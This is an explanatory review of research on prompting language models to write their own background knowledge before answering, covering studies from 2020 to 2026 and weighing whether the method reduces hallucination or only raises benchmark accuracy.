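# Prompting Language Models to Write Their Own Background Knowledge, and the Effect on Hallucination

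## What it means for a model to write its own background knowledge

Generated knowledge is text in which a language model states facts about a question, and which is then added to the input of the model that answers it. Liu, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning*, give an example from golf. When asked to judge only the statement "Part of golf is trying to get a higher point total than others", a model answered yes, with a score of 1.00 out of 1. When the sentence "The player with the lowest score wins" was added in front, the same model answered no, also with a score of 1.00. GPT-3, an early large language model from OpenAI, wrote the added sentence, with no person or search engine supplying it. GPT-3 had been given the golf statement and a few worked examples of questions paired with useful facts.

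The generator is the model that writes the facts, and the reader is the model that answers with those facts in its input. In the golf case they were two different models. Often one model does both jobs. The facts it writes then add nothing that it did not already hold in some form, so any benefit has to come from better use of that knowledge.

### Weights, prompts and parametric knowledge

A language model is a program that takes in text and predicts what comes next. Its developers train it on huge amounts of writing, adjusting its weights (the numbers that determine its predictions, 175 billion of them in the largest GPT-3) until the predictions fit the writing well. The model learns to approximate fluent text, none of which is labeled true or false, as OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* (2025) points out.

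The prompt is the text that a user or a program gives the trained model. It can contain a question, instructions, worked examples or background facts. *Unleashing the potential of prompt engineering for large language models*, a review by Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2023), reports that small changes to the prompt can change the output a good deal, and lists generated knowledge among the more advanced prompting techniques. In its basic form, this technique changes only the prompt, not the model's weights.

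Parametric knowledge is what a model can produce from its weights, or parameters, alone. Researchers usually measure it by closed-book question answering, which means asking factual questions with no outside text in the input. A wrong answer on such a test is ambiguous. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of asking which famous band played its first gig at the Boardwalk club (Oasis). A model that gets this wrong may never have stored the fact, or it may have stored it in a form that lets it answer "where did Oasis first play?" but not the reverse question.

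Calderon and colleagues separate the two cases with two tests. They count a fact as stored if the model can reproduce it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the answer. They count it as known only if the model also answers four bare questions about it, two in each direction, with more than half of the gradable replies to each question correct. A fact that is stored but not known is a recall failure. Generating text on the same topic might help the model recall such a fact, but it can supply a fact missing from the weights only by inference or luck.

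### False statements and unfaithful ones

A hallucination is a plausible but false statement by a model. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025), Kalai, Nachum and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for Kalai's birthday and told it to reply only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three attempts, all wrong.

The word "hallucination" also has an older sense, from research on automatic summaries, where the output is judged against the source document. Maynez, Narayan and colleagues (2020), in *On Faithfulness and Factuality in Abstractive Summarization*, had people check machine-written summaries this way and found substantial invented content from every system. A summary can depart from its document and still be true of the world. For example, if a passage states that water has a smell, the summary benchmark *FaithBench* (2024) would count "water is odorless" as a hallucination. It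 is clearer to call such a sentence unfaithful to its input, and to keep "hallucination" for falsehoods.

Bang, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *HalluLens*, instead define hallucination as inconsistency with the training data or the input. Under this definition, a model whose training data ended in September 2023 does not hallucinate if it names Tokyo as the latest Summer Olympics after the 2024 Paris games have taken place, because its outdated answer matches what it learned. They reasonably argue that judging truth requires an outside authority, which people can dispute, whereas judging consistency requires only material the model had. But outsiders can rarely inspect a leading model's training data, and people who rely on an answer mostly want to know whether it is true.

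Hallucination rates from two different tests often cannot be compared directly, because the tests define hallucination differently. *A comprehensive taxonomy of hallucinations in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a field that is still settling its categories, and *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026) warns that a comparison across hallucination benchmarks "partly compares definitions rather than methods".

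An answer based on generated knowledge can contain one kind of error without the other. *The Map of Misbelief* (2025) describes a case where the input gives 2001 as the year Google was founded and the model answers 1998, which is correct but unfaithful. If a generator had written the sentence about 2001, a reader model that follows its input would answer 2001, which is faithful but false. A test that only checks whether answers agree with the supplied text would give that answer a perfect score.

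*Knowledge-Augmented Language Model Prompting for Zero-Shot Knowledge Graph Question Answering* (Baek, Aji and Saffari, 2023) reports an experiment in which GPT-3 was asked where the musician Alex Chilton died. With no added facts, it described a car accident in 1979. With true facts in the prompt, it correctly answered that he died of a heart attack in New Orleans in 2010. With false facts, it answered that he died of pancreatic cancer in Los Angeles in 2000. The paper presents this as a strength, since users can update a model's answers without retraining it. The same behavior is a liability when a model generates the facts, because a model that can invent a car accident in an answer can also invent one in the background it writes. A false statement in that background can then lead to a wrong answer, which is called error propagation.

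Skill at following supplied text and skill at recalling facts also seem to be fairly separate. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) scored 15 models on both. OpenAI's o3 got 57.1% on closed-book questions but only 36.2% on a test of whether long answers keep to a given document. The smaller GPT-5 mini got 16.0% and 58.3%. So a model that follows a supplied document well may still be bad at writing its own background knowledge. This is a concern when a model recalls facts badly and then closely follows the text it wrote.

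### Retrieval, reasoning and a confusing name

Retrieval and generated knowledge both add a few sentences to the question, but retrieval takes them from an existing source such as Wikipedia. Retrieved text can contain facts that are absent from the model's weights, including facts newer than the training data, and a person can check the source. Generated knowledge has neither advantage, but it is convenient and can fit questions that no database covers. Liu and colleagues developed their method partly because many tests of common sense have no suitable collection of facts to search.

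The names of the methods do not keep this distinction, which can mislead readers. "Knowledge-augmented prompting" sometimes means generated knowledge, but Baek and colleagues also used the name for KAPING, a retrieval method in which no language model writes the knowledge. KAPING looks up the people, places or works that the question mentions in a knowledge graph, a database that stores facts as triples such as (Lady Susan, written by, Jane Austen). It then ranks the triples by their similarity to the question and puts the top ten in the prompt.

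Baek and colleagues compared generated knowledge with their own method, KAPING, and found that generated knowledge mostly did worse than adding nothing. On one set of questions, accuracy averaged over eleven models was 29.6% with no added facts, 22.7% with generated knowledge and 47.9% with KAPING. The drop from generated knowledge varied widely between models. One mid-sized model, OPT with 6.7 billion weights, fell from 29.8% to 11.5%, while the largest GPT-3 fell only from 63.6% to 62.1%. All of these models are now old. A claim that "knowledge-augmented prompting" reduces hallucination may be based on KAPING's results, which are not evidence that generated knowledge helps.

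Chain-of-thought prompting is a related but different technique, in which the model writes out the intermediate steps of a solution. Generated knowledge states facts and leaves the inference to the reader. Liu and colleagues followed this distinction strictly in the examples they wrote for the generator. For the question of how many wings penguins have, their example of useful knowledge was that birds have two wings and that a penguin is a kind of bird. They rejected "Penguins have two wings" because it gives the answer directly.

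The distinction has become less clear with reasoning models, which write a reasoning trace before the final answer. On factual questions, the trace often contains recalled facts that the prompt didn't ask for. Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026), in *Thinking to Recall*, show an example in which a model lists the kings of Nepal to name the tenth. Ma and Hewitt (2026), in *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models*, consider this kind of reasoning qualitatively different from the kind used to solve problems in mathematics or code. It looks a lot like generated knowledge that the model has written without a special prompt.

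### The first attempts

In 2020 two groups tried the idea on models that were tiny by current standards. In *How Context Affects Language Models' Factual Predictions*, Petroni, Lewis and colleagues (2020) mainly tested whether retrieved text would help BERT, a Google model that fills in a missing word. Their questions were sentences with a blank, such as one about the astronomer Allan Sandage's field. As a side test, they had a separate model, trained on news articles, write five sentences in response to each question, then gave them to BERT as context.

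The generated context did slightly more harm than good. BERT filled in the right word 30.5% of the time with no context, 29.0% with generated context and 42.8% with retrieved text. In the largest group of questions, generated context raised the score for 13 of the 41 relations (types of fact, such as what position a player plays). It turned 7.0% of all answers in that group from wrong to right and 8.2% from right to wrong. The effect depended largely on whether the generator had written the correct answer somewhere in its five sentences. Improvements outnumbered losses by 4.6% to 2.0% when it had, but losses outnumbered improvements by 6.2% to 2.5% when it had not.

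Petroni and colleagues also offer an explanation for the losses. BERT was also trained to predict whether one passage plausibly follows another, and they think this helps it disregard off-topic context. When they supplied a passage about an unrelated person or thing, BERT classified it as a plausible continuation only 10 to 14% of the time, and its accuracy barely changed (30.0%). It classified the generated sentences as plausible more than 95% of the time, since they were on topic by construction, whether or not they were true. One question asked for the position of Giacomo Tedesco, an Italian footballer who played in midfield. The generator wrote that he could play fullback, wing or centre, apparently confusing him with a rugby player, and BERT answered "fullback". Without the context, BERT had also answered incorrectly, with "center", but had given that answer a lower probability.

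The other early method, self-talk, is closer to later practice. In *Unsupervised Commonsense Question Answering with Self-Talk*, Shwartz, West and colleagues (2020) believed they were the first to generate knowledge from a language model and feed it into question answering as if it came from outside. For each task, they wrote question templates by hand, such as "What is the purpose of", which the generator completed with something from the problem, such as "the internship?" The generator then answered its own question, in this case with a short sentence about helping people find jobs. Shwartz and colleagues called these answers clarifications and generated many for each problem. The reader model scored every answer choice with every clarification and picked the choice that formed the most probable text with any single clarification.

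Self-talk beat the same kind of model without clarifications on four of six multiple-choice benchmarks. On a test of physical common sense, the best set-up scored 69.5% against 63.4%. Self-talk made no real difference on a fifth benchmark and did much worse on the sixth, CommonsenseQA, scoring 26.9% against 34.0%. Another limitation was that every new task needed new templates, which Liu and colleagues later replaced with a handful of examples.

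### What the evidence has to settle

Nearly all of the figures above are accuracies, which cannot show whether writing background knowledge reduces false answers, because a model can also abstain, or decline to answer. OpenAI reports that on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, o4-mini answered 24% correctly and gpt-5-thinking-mini 22%. But o4-mini was wrong on 75% of the questions, while gpt-5-thinking-mini was wrong on 26% because it abstained on about half. If writing background knowledge leads a model to give a mixture of right and wrong answers where it would have abstained, both accuracy and hallucination will rise.

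False background text can sometimes lead a model to the right answer, so a gain in accuracy does not prove that the generator wrote the truth. In the self-talk study, Shwartz and colleagues asked people to rate clarifications that had changed a wrong answer into a right one. These came from both their generators and the existing knowledge sources they compared. The raters judged only about 60% to be factually correct and about 40% to be helpful. Some of the clarifications that seemed unhelpful may have worked just by adding relevant words. Experiments have to measure directly how often false text leads to a wrong answer instead, and whether anything can catch it first.

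## Comparisons with short generated statements

Many studies of generated knowledge compare a reader model's accuracy on a set of questions with and without a sentence or two of generated facts. The best-known example is Liu and colleagues' 2021 test of generated knowledge prompting. Later groups trained the generator, or used one model to both generate the facts and answer the questions, but they mostly kept the same comparison.

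### Writing the statements and choosing an answer

For each benchmark, Liu and colleagues wrote a prompt with a one-line instruction (such as "Generate some numerical facts about objects"), five worked examples and a slot for a new question. They wrote the example statements by hand for two of the four benchmarks, took them from the dataset for a third, and used Google snippets for the fourth. One statement, "A yard is three feet" for a question about the number of feet in a yard, came close to breaking their rule against stating the answer.

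GPT-3 then followed the pattern and wrote a statement after the new question. It did this 20 times per question, with some randomness in word choice so that the statements differed. Liu and colleagues removed repeats and empty lines, and cut each statement off at 64 tokens (words or pieces of words).

The reader never saw two statements together. Each statement went in front of its own copy of the question, which gave up to 20 augmented questions, and the bare question stayed in the pool as well. For every version, the reader gave each answer choice a probability, scaled so that the choices added up to 1. The final answer was the choice with the highest probability under any version:

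score(*a*) = max { *p*(*a* | *q*₀), *p*(*a* | *q*₁), …, *p*(*a* | *q*₂₀) }

Here *a* is an answer choice, *q*₀ is the question alone, and *q*₁ to *q*₂₀ are the question with one statement in front. Under this rule, a statement affects the outcome only if it makes the reader more confident in some choice than any other version of the question does.

In one of their published examples, the question is "the word children means [M] or more kids", where [M] replaces a number. T5, the Google model used as the reader, gave "one" a slightly higher probability than "two". Adding the generated statement "The word child means one kid" raised the probability of "two" to 0.91, leaving at most 0.09 for "one". The last two rows of the table are invented examples that show what happens when a false statement is added to the pool.

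| Text in front of the question | "one" | "two" | Scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.37 | 0.35 | Published |
| The word child means one kid. | at most 0.09 | 0.91 | Published for "two" |
| Children is the plural of child. | 0.15 | 0.80 | Invented |
| A single kid counts as children. | 0.95 | 0.03 | Invented |

The maximum rule picks the answer with the highest confidence, whether or not the statement supporting it is true. With only the two published rows, it picks "two". With all four, it picks "one" because 0.95 is higher than 0.91, even though two true statements support "two".

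Liu and colleagues also tried averaging the probabilities over all versions of the question, and multiplying them. In the example, averaging gives "two" a score of 0.52 and "one" at most 0.39, so the true statements outweigh the false one. Multiplying also favors "two", by 0.0076 to at most 0.0047, but a single low probability can change the result. If the false statement had given "two" a probability of 0.01 instead of 0.03, "one" could have scored higher.

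On real questions from the development set of QASC, a school science benchmark, the maximum rule did best, scoring 58.32% against 56.26% for averaging and 55.94% for multiplying. A plausible reason is that most of the 20 statements are uninformative, so averaging dilutes the one that helps. If so, a single useful statement was more common in this test than a single convincing false one. But the difference is only about two points, on one benchmark with one reader. Accuracy stopped rising at about 20 statements and then started to fall, which Liu and colleagues think may be due to noise. Under the maximum rule, each additional statement could make the reader very confident in a wrong answer.

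### Results and controls

"Generated Knowledge Prompting for Commonsense Reasoning" used four multiple-choice benchmarks. In NumerSense, the model fills in a missing number word from zero to ten, or "no". CommonsenseQA has five choices per question and QASC has eight. In CommonsenseQA 2.0, the model judges whether a statement is true. When a T5 model with 11 billion parameters answered the questions without training on the benchmarks, generated knowledge raised its accuracy from 64.05% to 72.47% on NumerSense, from 39.89% to 47.26% on CommonsenseQA and from 44.89% to 55.00% on QASC.

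The gains were smaller for fine-tuned readers, which had extra training on the benchmark. Accuracy rose from 76.74% to 80.33% on QASC and from 70.2% to 73.03% on CommonsenseQA 2.0. On CommonsenseQA it rose only from 85.18% to 85.34%, and random sentences gave about the same result (85.42%).

These scores are now mainly useful for comparison with one another. *The Ouroboros of Benchmarking* (2025), a review of reasoning benchmarks, found that at least one model family had reached 80% on nearly all of those released before 2025.

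Adding any text to a question might change a reader's answer, so Liu and colleagues ran several controls. In one, GPT-3 wrote random sentences without seeing the question. In another, it saw the question but simply carried on writing from it, with no request for knowledge. In a third, it wrote 20 direct answers in place of the 20 statements. The table gives the accuracy of the T5 reader without task training, in percent, on the development sets. (The NumerSense and QASC results above are from the test sets, so they differ.)

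| Added text | NumerSense | CommonsenseQA | QASC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 67.5 | 39.89 | 48.16 |
| Random sentences | 68.5 | 21.79 | 49.35 |
| Continuations of the question | 70.5 | 42.51 | 55.83 |
| GPT-3's direct answers | 73.0 | 51.84 | 52.48 |
| Generated knowledge | 78.0 | 47.26 | 58.32 |

Random sentences cut accuracy on CommonsenseQA almost to 20%, the rate expected from guessing. The bare question was still in the pool, so the random sentences must have led T5 to assign higher confidence to wrong answers than it had given its original answers. The danger in the invented example therefore occurs in practice, even when the added text is true or irrelevant.

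The continuations are the most informative control, because they are about the right subject but the model was not asked for facts. They produced about three quarters of the gain from generated knowledge on QASC (7.7 of 10.2 points), but less than a third on NumerSense. So the request for knowledge mattered a lot for questions about numbers, while much of the benefit on the science questions came from having any related text.

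On CommonsenseQA, GPT-3's direct answers helped T5 more than its statements did. Given a few worked examples, GPT-3 itself scored 71.58% on CommonsenseQA and 66.09% on QASC, well above T5 with GPT-3's statements. On these two benchmarks, some of the gain probably came from giving a weaker model information from a stronger one. That explanation is weaker for NumerSense, where GPT-3 alone scored only 60.5%. It also doesn't explain the gains of the fine-tuned readers on QASC and CommonsenseQA 2.0, since those readers were already better than GPT-3.

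Generated statements compared well with retrieval when there was no suitable source to search. On the NumerSense test set, T5 scored 72.47% with generated knowledge but only 65.10% with sentences retrieved from Wikipedia and a collection of general facts. On CommonsenseQA 2.0, Google snippets did about as well as generated knowledge (73.3% and 73.03%). Retrieved facts did far better on QASC, with 76.89% on the development set, but these were the facts the dataset's writers had used to build the questions, and an ordinary search would not find them as reliably.

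### The size of the generator and the reader

On NumerSense, statements from the full GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, raised T5's accuracy by 10.5 points. Statements from a version with 6.7 billion parameters raised it by 5.0 points, and those from versions with 1.3 billion and 0.4 billion gave no significant gain.

Liu and colleagues also gave GPT-3 its own statements as input, and its accuracy on NumerSense rose by 9.0 points. This is better evidence than the T5 results that writing facts down can help a model use knowledge it already has, because no second model contributed anything. It is still not a clean test of recall, because GPT-3 was given five worked examples when generating the statements, and up to 21 versions of each question instead of one when answering.

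Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *TSGP*, got large gains from statements written by GPT-2, an older OpenAI model with 1.5 billion weights, so the failure of the 1.3-billion version does not show that small models cannot write useful knowledge. GPT-2 wrote 20 statements per question, and they kept only one. They say they chose it by mutual information, a measure of how closely the statement and the question depend on each other. As printed, though, their formula divides by the probability of the question, which is the same for all 20 statements, so it selects the statement to which GPT-2 gave the highest probability given the question.

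GPT-2 then wrote up to 500 possible answers of its own, and another model picked the answer choice closest to them in meaning. On CommonsenseQA, accuracy was 32.3% for GPT-2 alone, 45.5% with the generated statement, 43.9% with the generated answers and 49.1% with both. On OpenBookQA, another science benchmark, the statement raised accuracy only from 22.8% to 30.0%, while the generated answers alone raised it to 42.0%.

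This result may differ from the earlier one because a different model used the generated statements. The 1.3-billion-parameter GPT-3 generated statements for a model about eight times its size that already answered two thirds of the questions correctly. GPT-2 generated statements for its own use and started from a much lower accuracy. Perhaps a generator has to be good compared with the model that uses its statements, rather than large in absolute terms.

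### Training a separate generator

A small generator can also improve with training. *Rainier* (Liu, Hallinan and colleagues, 2022) trained one with 0.77 billion weights in two stages. The generator first learned to imitate statements from a version of GPT-3 with 13 billion weights. Reinforcement learning then adjusted its weights to increase a numerical reward.

The reward depended on a separate reader with fixed weights. For each statement, the program took the reader's score for the correct answer minus its score for the highest-scoring wrong answer, once with the statement and once without. It squeezed both margins into the range from −1 to 1, and the reward was half the difference between them. Whether or not it was true, a statement that turned a clearly wrong answer into a clearly right one got a reward near +1, and one that did the opposite got a reward near −1.

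On five benchmarks used in its training, Rainier's statements raised the reader's average accuracy from 55.07% to 60.36%. With statements from GPT-3, the much larger model Rainier had imitated, the reader averaged 59.54%. GPT-3's statements helped more on four benchmarks outside the training, where they raised the average from 39.59% to 45.00%, compared with 41.53% for Rainier's, though GPT-3 was given worked examples for each task. Rainier's statements also helped readers not used in its training, so it had not just learned what helps one particular model.

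A net gain of this kind can include many losses. Among the statements that Liu, Hallinan and colleagues had experts examine, 420 had changed a wrong answer to a right one and 246 had done the reverse. A later method, *Crystal* (2023), trained knowledge generation and knowledge use to adapt to each other.

Parametric Knowledge Guiding is meant for cases where a company wants a powerful model to answer questions in a specialized field, but can't retrain it or doesn't want to send private data to its owner. In *Augmented Large Language Models with Parametric Knowledge Guiding*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2023) instead trained a small open model, LLaMA-7B, to write the background, using each benchmark's training questions as input. The desired output was a Wikipedia table for NQ-Table (questions people had typed into Google), an explanation for the medical exam questions of MedMC-QA, and a short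 lecture for the school questions of ScienceQA. The reader, a version of OpenAI's InstructGPT with up to 175 billion weights, then received the question and the generated background.

One question was how many pages *The Old Man and the Sea* has. The trained generator wrote what looks like a row from a table, with the author, the language, the genre and the number 127. When InstructGPT wrote its own background, it included the year of publication, a film and a Pulitzer Prize, but no page count. The table below gives the reader's accuracy in percent.

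| Text given to InstructGPT | NQ-Table | MedMC-QA | ScienceQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 16.9 | 44.4 | 71.66 |
| Its own step-by-step reasoning | 21.4 | 41.5 | 70.22 |
| Its own background document | 23.5 | 44.4 | 72.08 |
| Passages from a trained retriever | 24.3 | not tested | not tested |
| Background from the trained generator | 28.8 | 47.4 | 80.76 |

The trained generator did best on all three benchmarks, but recall of knowledge the models already had is only one possible reason. Its training data included thousands of questions from each benchmark (about 161,000 for MedMC-QA), with background text that may have contained facts InstructGPT lacked. It could also process the pictures that accompany some ScienceQA questions, which InstructGPT could not.

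Some of the generated background also included the answer. For a ScienceQA question about the wettest month in Christchurch, New Zealand, the generated text listed all three choices as incorrect, including May, and then gave May as the answer, which is right. Such a text leaves the reader little to work out. The comparison also omits an obvious alternative, training the small model to answer the questions itself.

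Weak generators sometimes lowered accuracy substantially. When Luo and colleagues replaced LLaMA-7B with a 2.7-billion-weight version of OPT, an open model from Meta, accuracy on MedMC-QA fell to 34.4%, ten points lower than with no background. The generated text must have caused InstructGPT to miss many questions it would otherwise have got right. On ScienceQA, accuracy with OPT was 79.5%, almost as high as with LLaMA-7B.

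The two groups disagree about which readers benefit most. In the generated knowledge prompting study, smaller T5 readers gained more than larger ones. Luo and colleagues found the opposite with the InstructGPT family. The three smaller models stayed at or near zero on NQ-Table with or without the background, and the 6.7-billion version fell from 36.76% to 32.87% on ScienceQA. The Rainier experiments suggest how both findings may hold, since gains there were largest for weak readers that could still do the task to some extent. Readers that can hardly do the task cannot use the generated knowledge, while very good ones rarely need it.

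### Writing out knowledge before reasoning

Huang, Zhong and colleagues (2025), in *Empowering Self-Learning of LLMs*, used one model, a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion weights, both to write the knowledge and to reason from it. In their method, SKE-Learn, the model first writes a numbered list of relevant facts and principles, which they call explicit inner knowledge, then refers to the items by number as it reasons. For example, when the model is asked for the value of x << 3 in Python, with x equal to 1, it writes down what the left shift operator does, then uses this "knowledge 1" to work out 1 × 2³ = 8.

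With this prompt and no further training, average accuracy over six benchmarks was 52.79%, compared with 49.06% when the model just answered. This baseline was fairly demanding because the model was probably already writing some explanation. Huang and colleagues think its earlier training had taught it to give long answers with detailed analysis. Explicitly asking the model to think step by step lowered the average to 44.07%.

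The results behind this average differ widely between benchmarks. Almost half of the total gain came from BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, where accuracy rose from 16.82% to 27.56%. But a prompt that only repeated the question reached 29.90% on BBH, so the gain there is weak evidence that the written knowledge helped. Natural Questions, a test of factual questions without answer choices, provides stronger evidence, because accuracy rose from 24.04% to 29.89%, while repeating the question lowered it to 21.16%. On AGIEval, a collection of exam questions, writing out knowledge reduced accuracy from 45.93% to 44.39%.

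Huang and colleagues then trained the model on its own output:

1. The model read a passage from a collection of science text based on Wikipedia. It made up a question about the passage, wrote down the relevant knowledge and reasoned to an answer.
2. GPT-4 compared the knowledge with the passage and gave it a score from 0 to 10. It also scored the reasoning.
3. The model trained on about 5,000 pieces each of knowledge and reasoning that had scored at least 8. It also trained on some of GPT-4's scores, to learn how to grade, and on 25,000 general examples.
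4. In three more rounds, the model graded its own output against the passages and trained on what passed.

The average rose to 54.35% after the first round and 56.54% after the fourth. Training on the general examples alone gave 53.87%, so most of the first round's gain may have been unrelated to knowledge. The later rounds improved accuracy further, but mainly on reasoning tasks. Accuracy on Natural Questions ended at 32.05%, only about two points higher than with the prompt alone.

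GPT-4 also graded the knowledge that the model wrote for the benchmark questions. These grades improved in the first round and then leveled off, while those for reasoning kept rising. This suggests that the later rounds taught the model to use its knowledge better, without making that knowledge more accurate. Replacing the model's knowledge with knowledge from GPT-4 or a larger Llama model improved the answers further, so the quality of its own knowledge still limited the small model. But good knowledge did not guarantee a right answer, and the knowledge grade matched the result (high for a right answer, low for a wrong one) in only about two thirds of cases.

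The study's only direct evidence that SKE-Learn reduces hallucination is a single example. When asked how many positive integers have three digits, the untrained model stated a false counting rule and chose 999. The trained model wrote that the count is the largest number minus the smallest, plus one, which gives the correct answer of 900. This example does not show how often the model states false rules before or after training.

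### Why accuracy rose, and whether false answers fell

A comparison with and without generated knowledge shows how much accuracy changed, but not why. In one success reported by Sun and colleagues, the question was which large land mass is home to the most monkeys, and GPT-2 alone chose the Amazon basin. It then wrote that the world's largest monkey colony lives on Madagascar. With that statement added, the system chose the African continent, which the benchmark counts as correct. But Madagascar has no native monkeys (its best-known primates are lemurs). The statement was false but still helped, probably because it pointed towards Africa.

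Such cases may well be a minority, since raters judged most of the answer-changing statements in the 2021 study to be true. An experiment can separate them from real recall only by changing the content of the statements while keeping everything else the same.

In a multiple-choice test, the answering model has to pick an option, so wrong answers fall by exactly as much as right answers rise. The gains above are reductions in error in this narrow sense. Natural Questions and NQ-Table have no answer choices, so a model can abstain, but the studies report only the share of correct answers on them, which doesn't separate wrong answers from abstentions.

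A more recent experiment, in *Commonsense on Demand* (Jayaweera, Yanqui and Dorr, 2025), gives some reason for concern. It tested two newer models, Llama-3.1-70B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, on natural language inference, in which a model reads two sentences and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it, or leaves the matter open ("neutral"). Each model first wrote one sentence of commonsense knowledge about the pair, then chose a label in a separate session with that sentence in the prompt. The table gives accuracy in percent on the benchmarks SNLI and ANLI, without and with the generated sentence.

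| Benchmark and model | All pairs, without | All pairs, with | Neutral pairs, without | Neutral pairs, with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI, Llama-3.1-70B | 69.53 | 65.94 | 57.13 | 31.53 |
| SNLI, gpt-oss-120b | 76.84 | 79.17 | 95.78 | 73.86 |
| ANLI, Llama-3.1-70B | 63.25 | 63.84 | 51.39 | 36.91 |
| ANLI, gpt-oss-120b | 68.61 | 66.77 | 76.06 | 42.96 |

Overall accuracy rose in two settings and fell in two. In all four, the models got better at recognizing support and contradiction, but much worse at recognizing when the first sentence neither supported nor contradicted the second. The generated knowledge may not be the only cause, because the two prompts also differed in wording, and only the prompt without it asked for a short explanation.

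Jayaweera and colleagues also tried using the sentence only when it was likely to help. Another model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, rated how helpful each sentence was, and they kept the answer based on it only if the rating was high. This beat the answers without generated knowledge by 3.87 to 8.5 points. But Claude had seen the correct labels when rating the sentences, so the result shows what might be achieved by a filter with access to the correct labels, which wouldn't be available in practice.

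Answering "neutral" differs from abstaining, but both require a model to detect when it lacks grounds for a definite answer. In one SNLI pair, the first sentence describes a woman helping a girl with an experiment, and the second says that a mother is helping her child. Without generated knowledge, the model answered "neutral", which is correct because nothing in the pair establishes that the two are related. With generated knowledge, the model first wrote that a mother is typically a woman who helps her child, then concluded that the woman was the girl's mother. The generated sentence is reasonable as common sense, so checking only whether it was true would not have prevented the mistake.

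## Comparisons with passages written from memory

A generator can write a whole passage, like an encyclopedia paragraph, instead of one or two sentences. Three groups tested this in 2022 on factual questions with short answers and no answer choices. Their main benchmarks were Natural Questions, TriviaQA (from quiz websites) and WebQuestions (from Google's search suggestions). All three scored answers by exact match, which counts an answer as right only if it matches one on the benchmark's list, ignoring details such as capitals and punctuation.

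### Reciting passages and taking a vote

*Recitation-Augmented Language Models* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2022) compares a language model to a student in a closed-book exam. A student asked for the tenth decimal of π has probably never read a sentence stating it, but may be able to recite "3.14159 26535" and count the decimals. A model also learned its facts from running text, so writing out a passage may be closer to its training than answering a question directly.

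Their method, RECITE, works as follows:

1. The prompt contains a few example questions. After each comes a line announcing that a certain Wikipedia paragraph contains the answer, and then a suitable passage. The new question comes last, and the model writes a passage for it.
2. The model receives its own passage with the question and some worked examples, and gives a short answer.
3. The program repeats this 20 times, with some randomness in the passages, and takes the most common answer.

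If a question depends on two facts, the model writes two passages in a row, so that the second can build on the first. One question was where in New York the director of the film *Big Stone Gap* is based. The model named the director, Adriana Trigiani, in the first passage and wrote in the second that she lives in Greenwich Village, which is the correct answer. With chain-of-thought prompting, the model gave only the less specific answers "New York City" or "Manhattan".

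The table gives the percent accuracy of Google's PaLM and UL2 models, Meta's OPT and OpenAI's Codex. HotpotQA is a benchmark of questions that need two facts to answer.

| Benchmark and model | Direct answer | 20 recitations and a vote |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions, PaLM | 25.76 | 28.70 |
| Natural Questions, UL2 | 10.16 | 14.16 |
| Natural Questions, OPT | 14.97 | 17.84 |
| Natural Questions, Codex | 31.45 | 35.84 |
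| TriviaQA, UL2 | 48.73 | 53.42 |
| TriviaQA, OPT | 45.90 | 49.02 |
| HotpotQA, PaLM | 20.51 | 26.46 |

These comparisons allow recitation 20 attempts and the direct answer only one, which matters a lot. Sun, Wang and colleagues also report how single attempts on TriviaQA turned out. Adding up their figures, an average attempt was right 45.7% of the time for UL2 and 42.6% for OPT, about three points *below* the direct answer in both cases. So a single sampled recitation made these models slightly worse, and the vote more than made up for it. (A passage written without randomness might do better than an average sampled one.)

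The comparison is fairer on HotpotQA, where chain-of-thought prompting also had 20 attempts and a vote, so voting can't explain recitation's small advantage. Recitation scored 26.46% against 23.73% with PaLM, 19.04% against 17.68% with UL2 and 17.77% against 16.89% with OPT.

Su, Patwary and colleagues (2023), in *Context Generation Improves Open Domain Question Answering*, a paper first released in 2022, give a mathematical reason for sampling several passages. In principle, the probability of an answer *a* to a question *q* is a sum over every passage *c* that the model might write:

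*p*(*a* | *q*) = Σ *p*(*a* | *c*, *q*) · *p*(*c* | *q*)

The first factor is the probability of the answer given the passage, and the second is the probability that the model writes that passage. Summing over all possible passages is infeasible, so the method samples eight, gets an answer from each and takes a majority vote. Passages that the model is more likely to write appear more often in the sample, so they already count for more in the vote.

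For example, one question was who had a number one hit in the 1980s with "Hold On to the Nights". Without passages, the model answered Ross Bagdasarian. It then wrote two passages about Richard Marx, the right answer, and one about Kim Wilde, so Marx won by two votes to one.

The prompts were more elaborate than RECITE's. For each new question, a search program picked the ten most similar questions from the benchmark's training set, and the prompt included them with their Wikipedia passages. The same model, with 530 billion parameters, served as generator and reader. The table gives the model's accuracy in percent.

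| Text given to the model | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | WebQuestions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 23.0 | 55.3 | 23.6 |
| One generated passage | 29.5 | 56.3 | 28.3 |
| Eight generated passages and a vote | 42.0 | 68.6 | 41.8 |

Here a single passage did help, but by only one point on TriviaQA. Voting accounted for about two thirds of the total gain on Natural Questions and more than nine tenths on TriviaQA. Like RECITE's, these results don't include a comparison with a vote over several answers written without a passage, so some of the benefit might come from asking repeatedly rather than from the background text.

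Voting is safer than the maximum rule in generated knowledge prompting because a false passage determines the final answer only if its answer is more common than any other. Voting protects against random mistakes but not against mistakes the model makes consistently.

A vote can also be correct when the passages behind it are false. When asked whether the bands Local H and For Against are both from the United States, UL2 placed Local H in San Diego, Los Angeles, Austin and Chicago in its four published recitations. At least three of these locations must be wrong, but all four support the correct answer, which is yes.

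In RECITE's error analysis, none of UL2's 20 recitations contained the right answer for 21% of the TriviaQA questions. For another 20%, at least one attempt gave the right answer, but a wrong answer won the vote. For only 6%, a recitation contained the right answer but no attempt gave it. In single attempts, UL2 answered correctly about 81% of the time when the recitation contained the answer and 21% when it did not. UL2 could usually find the answer in its own passages, so the remaining problems were writing a good passage and recognizing it among the others.

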